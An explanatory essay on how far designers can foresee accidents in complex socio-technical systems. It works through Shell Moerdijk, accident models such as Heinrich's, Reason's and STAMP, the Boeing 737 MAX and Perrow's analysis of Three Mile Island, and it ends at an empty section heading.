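# How far designers can foresee unintended behaviour in complex socio-technical systems

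## What counts as unintended behaviour, and what would it mean to foresee it?

Safety engineers try to work out how a system could hurt people before it goes into use. They calculate the strength of parts, test software against its specification and write procedures for staff. Chemical plants, aircraft and railways still cause harm in ways that nobody wanted or predicted, and investigators sometimes find that no equipment had broken. Engineers and disaster researchers have disagreed for decades about how much of this harm the designers could have foreseen. People who build and test generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) now face the same question.

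A *socio-technical system* is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build, use and oversee it. For a chemical plant, that means the reactors, the control software, the operators, the company's design office, the firms that supply its chemicals and the government inspectors. *Unintended behaviour* is anything such a system does that its designers did not want, whether or not any part of it failed. Designers may foresee unintended behaviour and accept it, or judge it too unlikely to guard against.

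### Losses, hazards and emergent properties

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject. In *STPA Handbook*, a guide to one method of searching for dangers in advance, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a *loss* as any outcome that the people with a stake in a system find unacceptable, such as death, injury, pollution, a failed mission or leaked data. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In their example of a nuclear power station, engineers cannot control the wind or the position of the nearest city, but they can control whether the station releases radioactive material. The release is therefore the hazard, and the wind is part of the environment. A hazard in this sense is always a condition of the whole system, unlike the wet floor or drum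 of acid that the word might describe in ordinary speech.

Safety is an *emergent property*, a property of the whole system that nobody can determine by examining each part separately. Whether a valve is safe, for example, depends on the vessel engineers connect it to, the vessel's contents and the people in control.

A *component failure* differs from an *unsafe interaction*, in which parts that each work as designed cause trouble together. If moisture corrodes a steel tank until it bursts under pressure, a component has failed, and a stronger tank or a better coating would have prevented the failure. Leveson and Thomas contrast this with the case of a car-rental company in Washington state, which fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto the state's ferries and switched off their engines. When the ferries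 sailed, the devices disabled the cars, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks had cleared the decks. An engineer who tested the device or the ferry on its own would have found nothing wrong. Leveson built an accident model, STAMP, around cases like this one, which result from a lack of control over the system rather than a chain of component failures.

### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

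The ferries did no lasting harm, but the same kind of interaction destroyed part of Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the south of the Netherlands, on 3 June 2014. The Dutch Safety Board published its official report in 2015, and Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* applies her method of accident analysis to the Board's findings.

The explosion happened in the plant's Unit 4800, where hydrogen reacts with a by-product over a bed of catalyst pellets containing copper, chromium and barium. Every three or four years the staff replace the pellets and restart the unit. Before they let in any hydrogen, they have to soak the new pellets in ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, and warm them up. The liquid trickles down from the top of the reactor through a plate that spreads it over the bed, but the plate works only if enough nitrogen flows through with the liquid. The ethylbenzene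 also carries heat away, so any dry patch in the bed has no cooling.

Operators began circulating ethylbenzene at 20:15 and started heating about 45 minutes later. From about 21:00 the flow to the second reactor was unstable, and in the last hour it fell almost to nothing twice. The nitrogen flow was also too low, and dry patches formed. The operator at the control panel saw the temperature rising more slowly than he expected and added heat at about 21:30.

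In the dry patches, the ethylbenzene began to react with barium chromate in the pellets. The reaction gave off heat that could not escape, and the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots. At the higher temperature, the ethylbenzene also reacted with copper oxide, which released gas. More heat made both reactions faster, a process chemists call a runaway.

The gas should have passed through a vessel that separates gas from liquid and gone on to the flare, which burns off the plant's waste gas. Liquid in a flare is dangerous, so the designers had fitted an automatic device that closed the vessel's outlet whenever the liquid rose too high. The liquid level had been swinging all evening. At 22:16 the device closed the outlet, as its designers intended, and the gas could no longer reach the flare. Half an hour later the pressure rose from about 7 bar to more than 93 bar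 in roughly two minutes, too fast for the relief valves to control. Temperature alarms sounded 23 seconds before the reactor exploded, and a separation vessel exploded 20 seconds after the reactor. The blast and burning pellets injured two people working opposite the unit, and debris landed 800 metres away.

Leveson returned to the case in 2026 in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, stressing that the protective equipment did not fail and that its design was at fault. That is right about the hardware, although one question remains open. The outlet closed twice that evening. It reopened after the first closure but not the second, and the Dutch Safety Board could not establish why. Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, a one-page summary for process engineers, attributes this to the operator, who did not reset the device. Leveson thinks the control software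 needs a closer look. The organisation, however, did not work as designed, since staff at Moerdijk repeatedly skipped Shell's procedure for assessing the risk of every change to its plants. So the case shows an unsafe interaction among sound pieces of equipment in a company that was breaking some of its own rules.

### Why nobody expected it

Everyone concerned believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst, because in 1977 Shell had heated the two together to 130°C and seen no reaction. But the catalyst used in 2014 was a different product. Around 2000 Shell compared catalysts from three manufacturers and chose a new one that it thought it could use without changing anything else. It made the comparison under conditions far from those in the plant and with no ethylbenzene present. In 2011 the manufacturer changed its production process, and the pellets then contained considerably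 more hexavalent chromium, a highly oxidised form of the metal. Nobody repeated the 1977 test with the new catalyst, which, according to Marsh, held more of its active metals in oxidised form than the one that had proved inert.

Shell had also had warnings at its own plants. At Nanhai in China, in 2010 or 2011 (Leveson gives both dates), a unit of the same design ran away during heating and reached a temperature hundreds of degrees above what its designers had thought possible. The gas outlet had closed there too, but operators opened it in time, and for that and other reasons the unit did not explode. The operators suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak. Moerdijk itself had a runaway in 1999, when staff let in hydrogen too fast. Shell added temperature safeguards but still maintained that a runaway could not happen in these reactors.

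A court in Den Bosch later fined Shell €2.5 million and ruled that it had not taken sufficient measures to prevent the explosion, according to NL Times' *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019). Shell's engineers had told the Safety Board's investigators that such an explosion was literally unimaginable to them. The ruling and the engineers' account can both be true, because "unforeseen" has at least three meanings, and Moerdijk illustrates all of them.

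*Someone other than the designers had the relevant knowledge.* The catalyst manufacturer knew that it had changed its process, but it sent Shell no separate notice because the new pellets still met the agreed specification. A reader could only infer the change from the safety information sheet. The manufacturer could not judge what the change would do in Shell's reactor because it did not know the reactor's details. Knowledge was also lost inside Shell. The design office had specified a heating rate of 30°C an hour, but the plant's operators, who wrote their own work instructions, found the design book too complicated to use, and the team on the night settled on 50°C an hour.

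*People had the facts but did not combine them.* In 2010 and 2011 safety staff at Moerdijk did a study of chemical reactions that covered Unit 4800. They had the safety information sheet, from which they could have learned that ethylbenzene reacts strongly with oxygen. The catalyst contains oxygen. They also had handbooks listing reactions between chromium oxide and many compounds in the same family as ethylbenzene. But they did not ask whether ethylbenzene could react with the catalyst. The outlet is a plainer example. Its designers knew that it had to keep liquid out of the flare and let gas reach it, but they built a device that met one requirement at the expense of the other.

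*The accepted belief was wrong.* The belief that ethylbenzene was harmless is an obvious but imperfect example, because it had been true of the catalyst Shell tested and became false as the product changed. The nitrogen flow is a clearer example. Shell's designers had calculated that the plate needed 475 kilograms an hour, but after the accident Shell worked out that it needed roughly 1,700. The plate got about 240 on the night, but even a crew that followed the design figure exactly would have supplied little more than a quarter of the gas needed. As far as the investigation shows, nobody knew the right figure before the accident.

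Each of these meanings calls for different work. Better communication can fix the first, and more thorough analysis the second. Only a new test, or someone who takes an odd result seriously, can correct the third, a wrong belief. Wrong beliefs are also the most damaging of the three, because people don't look for problems where they are sure there are none. Safety staff left the heating phase out of their studies because they firmly believed it was harmless, so the studies gave them no evidence against that belief.

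Disaster researchers described this pattern long before 2014. Barry Turner, an early theorist, wrote of an "incubation period" in which events that contradict accepted beliefs about a danger build up unnoticed. The retrospective *Barry Turner* sets out the stages of his model. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, traces this build-up to faults in how organisations handle information, which lead staff to filter out warning signals or fail to recognise them. Toft (1992), in *The Failure of Hindsight*, goes further, arguing that people have often known the cause of a man-made disaster beforehand and done little or nothing about it.

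An investigator who already knows that the chromium mattered will find the line about chromium at once. The safety staff had that line in front of them along with a great deal else, and the site's safety report alone ran to about 1,000 pages. Leveson herself warns that this kind of insight is usually impossible before the event. The presence of a fact in some document is therefore weak evidence that a competent person would have picked it out. Nanhai is much stronger evidence, because the reactor there had gone far beyond the temperature that Shell's engineers had declared to be its limit, and they could see that without hindsight.

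### Foreseeing a sequence and foreseeing a state

In one of its two senses, to foresee an accident is to predict the sequence of events that leads to it. To foresee the Moerdijk explosion in this sense, an analyst would have had to write down in advance that weak nitrogen flow would leave dry patches, that barium chromate would heat them, that copper oxide would then give off gas, that a fluctuating liquid level would shut the outlet, and that it would stay shut. It is hard to imagine anyone doing so. The investigators estimated that the plant's safety report could in principle have covered thousands of scenarios. Dutch law required ten, and none of the ten that Shell chose involved Unit 4800.

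Foreseeing a dangerous *state* takes much less knowledge than foreseeing how it will come about. Leveson lists only two hazards for the whole case: people's exposure to toxic chemicals, and an explosion or fire. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep such a list to about seven to ten entries and to word each one so that it applies whatever the cause. An engineer trying to prevent "gas builds up in the reactor faster than it can escape" does not need to know which reaction will produce the gas. She can still ask why a high liquid level should close the path to the flare, why the unit has no emergency stop button, and why so few sensors monitor the bed.

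Listing a possible accident seems too easy to count as foreseeing it, since anybody can write "the reactor explodes" on a list. In 1997, Shell's reviewers recognised that an ethylbenzene explosion would have a huge impact, but left it out of their calculations because they thought it highly unlikely. The designers had also planned for excess pressure. They had built vessels to withstand at least three times the design pressure, and an emergency system that would bring the pressure down within half an hour. They had sized the relief valves for a fault in the hydrogen supply. But they did not know that the pressure could exceed the strength of the vessel in two minutes, which they could have learned only by understanding the chemistry.

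Engineers can use a list of dangerous states to decide what to guard against, but they also need some understanding of the sequences that lead to those states to judge how strong each guard must be and whether it is worth building. Theorists disagree about whether, for some accidents, neither the state nor the sequence can be foreseen even in principle. For all other accidents, the practical question is how many of a system's dangerous states designers can list, and how many of the sequences leading to them they can find, before the system goes into use.

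## How do accident models explain losses in systems whose parts work?

Anyone who lists a system's dangerous states, or the sequences that lead to them, already has some idea of how accidents happen, which safety researchers call an *accident model*. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, points out that most people who use an accident model are unaware of it, although it filters what they notice. For example, an engineer who thinks accidents begin with broken parts will look for broken parts.

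Researchers have usually built new models when the old ones could not account for the latest accidents. Hollnagel and Speziali (2008), in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, estimate that investigators' methods lag 20 years or more behind changes in technology and organisations.

### Chains and barriers

In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, compared an industrial accident to a row of falling dominoes. A worker's background leads to a personal fault, the fault leads to an unsafe act or a dangerous machine, and that leads to the accident and then the injury. In this model, a cause is an earlier event without which the next one would not have happened. The analyst works back from the injury until she finds a cause she can remove.

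Explaining an accident as a chain of events works well when something breaks, as Leveson concedes. It works badly when causes feed back on each other, as they did in the runaway reaction at Shell Moerdijk. The analyst also has to decide how far back to trace the causes. After the 1984 gas release at Bhopal in India, the plant's owner and the Indian government blamed a worker who had cleaned a pipe improperly. Leveson considers his role minor because the plant had by then deteriorated so much that almost any mistake could have set off a disaster.

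Heinrich also counted 29 minor injuries for every major one, and many safety managers have since assumed that preventing small mishaps also prevents large ones. The process industries, for instance, count leaks as an early sign of danger. But according to Leveson, leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major process accidents of recent decades.

James Reason, a British psychologist, replaced the dominoes with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a defence, such as an alarm, a relief valve or an inspection, and each has holes. Some holes open briefly when an operator slips. Managers and designers created others years earlier, such as poor training or a confusing control panel. Harm gets through only when the holes line up, so the analyst looks for weak or missing defences and recommends strengthening them. Leveson calls this a variant of the chain. That seems a little unfair,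 since Reason did much to turn investigators' attention from operators to organisations, but harm in his model still travels in a straight line.

An analyst who counts the slices in a Swiss cheese model can easily assume that they are independent. Shields, in *The Epistemic Value of Cautionary Tales*, describes how the airline pilot Bryce McCormick inspected the cargo bay of the new DC-10 and saw that its three hydraulic systems all ran through the same area. The aircraft had no manual backup, so one accident there could disable all its controls. McCormick taught himself to steer with engine power alone, and soon had to do so on a flight with passengers.

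A defence can also cause the harm itself. Shields describes a death in 1998 at a reactor site in Idaho, where a crew was preparing to service high-voltage equipment in a room with a carbon dioxide fire system. Staff had disabled the system with a software command. When the crew cut the power, the fire panel switched to its batteries and sent a stray pulse straight to the gas valve, bypassing the circuit that should have sounded an alarm 30 seconds before any release. Gas filled the room and killed one man. The panel did not send the pulse every time the power switched, so investigators struggled to reproduce the fault. An analyst who counted the fire system only as another slice of protection would have missed the hazard it created.

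### Drift and ordinary variation

Heinrich and Reason both start from something that went wrong, whereas the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen started from people doing their jobs under pressure. Managers want lower costs and staff want less effort, so everyone keeps finding small savings, each of which may move the work a little closer to the boundary of safe operation. Nobody can see that boundary, and as long as nothing bad happens, nobody has a reason to undo the changes. By the time an accident happens, the work is so close to the boundary that the particular slip that sets it off hardly matters.

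Rasmussen argued that this drift comes from people looking for ways to save money and effort, which makes it predictable and perhaps controllable. An analyst using his model identifies the pressures on people and what could counter them. Rasmussen wanted designers to make the boundary of safe operation visible and leave people room to recover from mistakes, which he thought would do more good than forcing everyone to follow procedures. Drift explains less when a system was unsafe from the start, and an analyst still needs engineering knowledge to locate the boundary.

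Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, went further and argued that an accident may need no failure or decline at all. Conditions at work never quite match the instructions, so people adjust, and these adjustments are usually why the work succeeds. Occasionally several ordinary adjustments coincide, amplify one another and cause an accident, which Hollnagel compares to resonance in physics. The Moerdijk operator's decision to add heat was an adjustment of this kind. Hollnagel's method, FRAM, therefore begins by describing how a job normally goes and how much each part of it varies. Its weakness is that analysts can mistake a reckless decision or a bad design for normal variation, and the model has no general measure of how much variation is too much.

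### STAMP: accidents as inadequate control

Leveson's model, STAMP, starts from *safety constraints*, which are conditions that a system must always meet, such as the pressure in a reactor never exceeding a certain value. An accident happens when the people and machines controlling the system fail to enforce a constraint. Leveson therefore measures risk by the strength of the controls, whereas older methods use the probability of failure.

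The basic unit is a loop. A *controller*, which may be a person or a computer, has a *process model*, its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. A thermostat's process model may be a single number, the room temperature. The controller applies its decision rules to the process model and issues a command. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, carries out the command. Sensors then measure the result and send feedback, which updates the process model for the next command.

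Leveson sorts the ways in which this loop can break:

- **Nobody has identified the hazard.** The makers of implanted pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly while a doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to use pacemakers in children, and the original safety analysis no longer covered the patients.
- **The decision rule is wrong.** The device that closed the gas outlet at Moerdijk responded only to the liquid level.
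- **The process model is wrong.** TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision, gives no instructions below 500 feet so that it does not disturb landings. If a pilot restarts it in flight and it begins with an altitude of zero, it will give no instructions until it gets an altimeter reading, and the pilot may think it is fully working.
- **Controllers clash, or each leaves the job to another.** On an Airbus approaching Bangalore, the pilot switched off his flight director and assumed that the co-pilot would do the same. The co-pilot did not, which put the aircraft in the wrong mode, and it crashed short of the runway.
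- **The command has no effect.** An actuator may be broken, or TCAS may order a climb that is too steep for the aircraft.
- **Feedback is missing, late or false.** A spacecraft's software may take noise from a sensor on a landing leg for touchdown, and shut off the engines while the craft is still falling.

STAMP also counts broken parts among the causes of accidents, so it covers the accidents that a chain of events explains well. In those cases the analyst also asks why the part failed and why nothing contained the failure.

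Control loops are arranged in levels. A company controls its plant through budgets and procedures, and learns about it through reports and audits. A regulator controls the company in the same way, and its process model can be just as wrong as a machine's. Leveson notes that at Moerdijk, Dutch inspectors mainly checked that Shell had the right documents and made only a few spot checks of whether anyone followed them. The inspectors therefore had poor feedback about the plant itself.

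STAMP does not use probabilities, so it gives little help to a manager who can fix only one of two hazards. Its focus on commands and feedback may also lead analysts to overlook other influences, such as a rival company's new product.

### Why organisations miss warnings

Feedback inside an organisation passes through people, who have to recognise a warning before they can pass it on. Barry Turner, the theorist of the incubation period, described large disasters as failures of foresight. He found several habits that keep warnings from having any effect. Staff dismiss complaints from outsiders because they assume outsiders do not understand the work. They also focus on a well-defined problem, which distracts them from a vaguer and more dangerous one.

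Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Seals in the booster rockets had come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and found reasons to accept it, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She found that the engineers hid nothing, followed NASA's rules and completed the required reviews.

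Pieces of foam regularly broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank during launch and damaged a few tiles, and NASA managers came to assume that the shuttle could withstand the impacts. In 2003 a piece punched a hole in Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return. The accident board, in a passage that Shields quotes, found that each decision leading to the accident had "seemed correct, routine, and indeed, insignificant and unremarkable".

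The warnings were much plainer at BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, than at NASA, where someone needed to question what everybody had come to accept. According to Leveson, company audits had identified serious risks at the refinery but nobody had acted on them, and the refinery discouraged staff from reporting safety problems upward. Its managers needed to listen to their own auditors.

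Managers can also miss a warning because they have the wrong picture of daily work. Hollnagel and others contrast *work as imagined*, the job as designers and managers picture it, with *work as done*. Leveson traces the gap to how people learn about a system. Designers form their picture before the plant exists, and they assume ideal or average parts, such as a valve that always takes the same time to close. Operators learn from the plant as it was built and as it has changed since. They almost never follow written instructions exactly, and much of the work would slow drastically if they did. Workers sometimes follow the rules exactly to put pressure on an employer without striking, a tactic called working to rule.

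After any accident, an investigator can find someone who departed from procedure, which helps explain why investigators attribute 70 to 80% of accidents to operator error. The figure is weak evidence that operators cause most accidents, since the same investigators would have found similar departures on days without an accident.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, and they tended to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was high. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the measured angle was still high.

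On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights a sensor on the left side of the aircraft gave a false reading, about 20 degrees too high on the first and 59 degrees on the second, and the flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down. These are mixed cases, in which a fault in one small part set off software that worked as Boeing had designed it.

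The fullest account of the design is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, published a narrower and more technical report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

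Boeing assumed that pilots would take an unwanted MCAS movement for a runaway stabiliser, a fault they know well, and would deal with it within four seconds. The figure came from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. An international panel that reviewed the aircraft's certification found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times, though the House committee quotes the panel as doubting a figure of three seconds, not four. In November 2012, two Boeing pilots tried the fault in a simulator during a tight turn. One reacted in about four seconds with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", a term the FAA uses for failures likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Boeing repeated this finding in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, but could find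 no record that anyone had sent any of them to the FAA.

The simulator tests were also easier to handle than the real fault. Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that might have caused the movement. The test pilots therefore did not have to cope with the other effects of a false reading, which include the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides of the cockpit disagree about airspeed and altitude. Both accident crews faced all of these together. The NTSB's timeline shows that the Ethiopian captain first used his trim switches against MCAS about 12 seconds after the stabiliser began to move.

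Each 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one of them on any flight. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four grades, which did not require a second sensor. The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would react promptly, so that assumption also justified the single sensor. Boeing had been more cautious with an earlier MCAS on a US Air Force tanker. That version read at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and the pilot could cancel it by pulling back on the control column.

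MCAS also became much stronger late in the design. At first it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds and in conditions that airliners rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to a footnote in the NTSB's report, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change and kept the same rating. But the rating still assumed that pilots would respond promptly, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the new trials included the missing alerts. The international panel reported that Boeing also did not describe the extension to low speeds in some certification documents. Boeing replies that it told the FAA about the change many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests.

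### The same crashes through five models

An analyst using Heinrich's model would list a false reading, a nose-down push, a crew that was slow to run the right checklist, and a dive. The obvious domino to remove is the crew's slow response, and the FAA tried that first. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered airlines to expand the runaway-stabiliser procedure in the flight manual and to emphasise that pilots should set two switches to cutout and leave them there. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew apparently did so, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. Flight recorder data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew did not follow the order to the end, but a remedy is weak if it works only when people in that position act perfectly.

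In Reason's model, the defences were the sensors, the hazard assessment, the flight manual, the crew and the regulator. Nearly all of them had the same hole, because Boeing assumed that pilots would cope. That assumption let Boeing do without a second sensor. Its chief executive later defended leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual on similar grounds, saying that pilots needed training in flying the aircraft more than details of its systems.

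Drift best explains how MCAS came to be so strong and so little known. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing function, because calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". A main goal of the programme was that pilots of the previous 737 should not need simulator training. On the morning of 30 March 2016, senior managers approved the stronger MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the manual, and an FAA official who had not heard of the redesign agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew of the redesign. Drift explains the four-second figure less well, because the figure had not been eroded over time and the panel found no evidence that it had ever been sound.

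Hollnagel's model is most useful for explaining the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the crash, when a different crew met the same fault and landed. Their captain noticed the trim moving by itself and used the cutout switches to stop it. After turning them back on, the captain saw the problem return and switched them off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. According to the NTSB, the crews on this flight and the two that crashed responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. This was ordinary variation, and because of it one crew survived and two died. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but the NTSB's account of that report doesn't mention the trim.

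A STAMP analysis would treat MCAS and the pilots as two controllers giving opposite commands to one stabiliser. MCAS had a false angle of attack in its process model and no second reading to check it against. Its decision rule let it activate repeatedly, which Boeing's engineers had judged no worse than a single activation. The Lion Air crew fought more than 20 activations. The pilots' process model did not include MCAS, and much of their feedback pointed to an airspeed problem. Higher in the control structure, Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, so it depended on Boeing for most of its feedback about the company.

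### Do systemic models explain too much?

On these accounts, almost everyone involved contributed to the crashes. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air alone (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), and the House committee listed far more. A critic can fairly ask how this helps the designers of the next aircraft. STAMP looks especially vulnerable to this criticism. Every loss breaks some safety constraint, so every accident counts as inadequate control by definition, and no accident could count against the model.

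MORT, a method from the 1970s, gives investigators a checklist of hundreds of questions, including whether top executives showed visible concern for safety. Leveson objects that such lists are too general to focus attention on a particular system. She also tested an earlier model of her own, with three levels of causes, on eight aerospace accidents. It helped her spot omissions and bias, but gave her little help in choosing which conditions and organisational factors to include.

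Leveson replies that a STAMP analyst starts with a specific hazard and then follows only the people and machines with some responsibility for controlling it. This narrows the search. For the 737 MAX, it leads to the sensor, the pilots' manual and the FAA's delegated approvals, and an analyst can ask about each of them before a crash. In 2004 she wrote only that her approach seemed likely to be more useful than MORT's checklist.

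Hollnagel and Speziali instead recommend FRAM or STAMP for systems in which trouble spreads quickly and which are too complicated to describe fully, such as a nuclear power station taken as a whole. The Swedish nuclear inspectorate, which published their study, added that most incidents in its industry are simpler and that investigators can use simpler methods for them. To choose a method, an investigator can ask whether anything similar has happened before and whether the damage was out of proportion to the event that set it off. This only partly answers the objection, because a designer has to choose a method before any accident has happened.

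Critics say these models predict little. Settling this would take a trial in which analysts search a system for flaws that other people already know about, and Leveson acknowledges that researchers have run very few good ones.

The 737 MAX also shows the limits of what any model can do, because Boeing's engineers found the right question without STAMP or FRAM, but nobody checked the answer. In December 2015 an engineer asked colleagues, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The following June another asked what would happen if the reading was faulty, and a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. A week later a meeting concluded that a false reading gave no reason to redesign MCAS. The colleague's answer was wrong, and MCAS did not shut down when it received false readings on two later flights.

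## Are some accidents impossible to foresee even in principle?

Two sociologists have argued that designers could not foresee some accidents just by checking an answer, as the engineers who worked on MCAS could have. Charles Perrow, an American who studied organisations, held that in certain systems trivial faults can combine in more ways than anyone could examine. John Downer, of the University of Bristol, argues that engineers can have good evidence for a belief, test it properly and still be wrong. Neither shares Barry Turner's assumption that there is always a warning before an accident, even if people miss it.

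### Faults that combine

In any large plant something is always slightly wrong. A valve sticks or a fuse blows, and a backup takes over. Perrow worried that two or more such faults might interact in a way that defeats the backups and confuses the operators. He called the result a *normal accident*, or *system accident*. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are inherent in the system, although he thought them rare. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001) summarises the theory and names two properties that make a system prone to these accidents.

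*Interactive complexity* is the degree to which a system's parts can affect one another in ways people do not expect or cannot see. The opposite of a complex system is a *linear* one, such as an assembly line, where each step feeds the next and a fault in the middle will not interact with one near the end. A chemical plant is more complex. Its engineers may, for example, use waste heat from one process to warm another, so that trouble in one can upset the other. Complexity also rises when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings.

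*Tight coupling* is a lack of slack in a system. The steps cannot wait, they must happen in a fixed order, and operators have only the substitutes the designers provided. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over an absent teacher's class. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so when part of it gives way, people can see what is happening but cannot stop it.

The two properties form a grid, with Perrow's examples in each cell:

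| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms |

Perrow expected system accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where operators neither understand the problem nor have time to work it out. He argued that complexity calls for decisions by the people nearest the work, who may notice a strange interaction, while tight coupling calls for fast decisions from the top. He doubted that one organisation could do both.

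Even a few kinds of component can fail together in a huge number of combinations. Perrow's (1981) *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* reports that the nuclear plant had one or two thousand valves, and that staff expected to find one or two in the wrong position from time to time. Among 1,000 valves there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 41 billion sets of four. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, and nothing distinguishes the few that are dangerous. Some rare coincidence is also likely to happen when enough of them are possible. If there are a billion independent coincidences, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 63%.

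### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. According to Perrow, a faulty valve probably started the accident by letting water into equipment that purified the plant's feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor's own cooling circuit. The feedwater stopped flowing. Backup pumps should have replaced it, but staff had closed two valves for a routine test and forgotten to reopen them. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling circuit then stuck open, and the reactor began to lose its coolant.

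The control panel indicated that the relief valve was closed, but the indicator showed only whether the valve had received a command to close. The plant had installed it after an earlier failure of the same valve. The valve had also been leaking for weeks, which made the readings from its drain pipe unreliable.

Emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor. The operators now had contradictory readings. Pressure was low in the core but high and rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. They had no gauge for the water level in the core, and steam forming there made the other instruments misleading. They had learned in training not to let the pressuriser fill completely, which can damage the plant, so they cut the emergency flow to about half. More than half the core melted. According to Perrow's later summary, all of it might have melted if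 somebody who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

Perrow counted four failures. The operators could easily have handled any one of them by itself, but together they were far worse. In Perrow's words, "minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand". So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to switch some off, and the computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind.

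A presidential commission mostly blamed the operators. Perrow thought this unfair, because cutting the flow of emergency water looked like a mistake only once people knew what had been happening. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, had shared the operators' fear of overfilling the pressuriser. After the accident, the company told its customers to keep the emergency water on. Another plant did so a few months later, with dangerous results, and the instructions went back to something closer to the old ones.

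### Had anyone foreseen it?

The best evidence against Perrow is in his own article. Relief valves of this kind had failed at least 11 times at other plants. On 24 September 1977 one stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators cut the emergency water for the same reason. The reactor was running at about 9% capacity, and they found the open valve before any damage occurred. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox investigated and wrote a memo recommending that the company warn its other customers. Only one colleague replied, and he had misunderstood the memo. It then stayed with the customer service department until after Three Mile Island.

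Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at a public utility that was thinking of buying a similar reactor, had meanwhile worked out much of the danger on paper. He described how a leak could make pressure rise in the pressuriser while it fell in the core, which could lead operators to cut the flow of water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received his report in November 1977, and Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978. Two months before the accident, the company replied that it had already considered these matters.

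Perrow answers that these became warnings only in hindsight. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and the customer service department had more urgent work. Even if operators had received the warning, they would still have had to recognise that their accident was the kind it described. That explains why nobody can act on every report, but two engineers working separately both picked this one out, which suggests that something distinguished it. Both had foreseen the dangerous state, in which a reactor is losing water while its operators think it has too much, though neither had predicted the closed valves or the misleading indicator.

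Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, concludes that it was not, and that management failures, especially in passing on information, readily explain it. An account from the National Academies also blames poorly trained operators and a regulatory process that let managers neglect their responsibilities. Perrow later conceded some of this in the 2001 entry. He describes the purest system accident as one in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, but adds that people at all levels of the company at Three Mile Island did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, which makes his main example doubtful by that standard.

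### Beliefs that are reasonable and wrong

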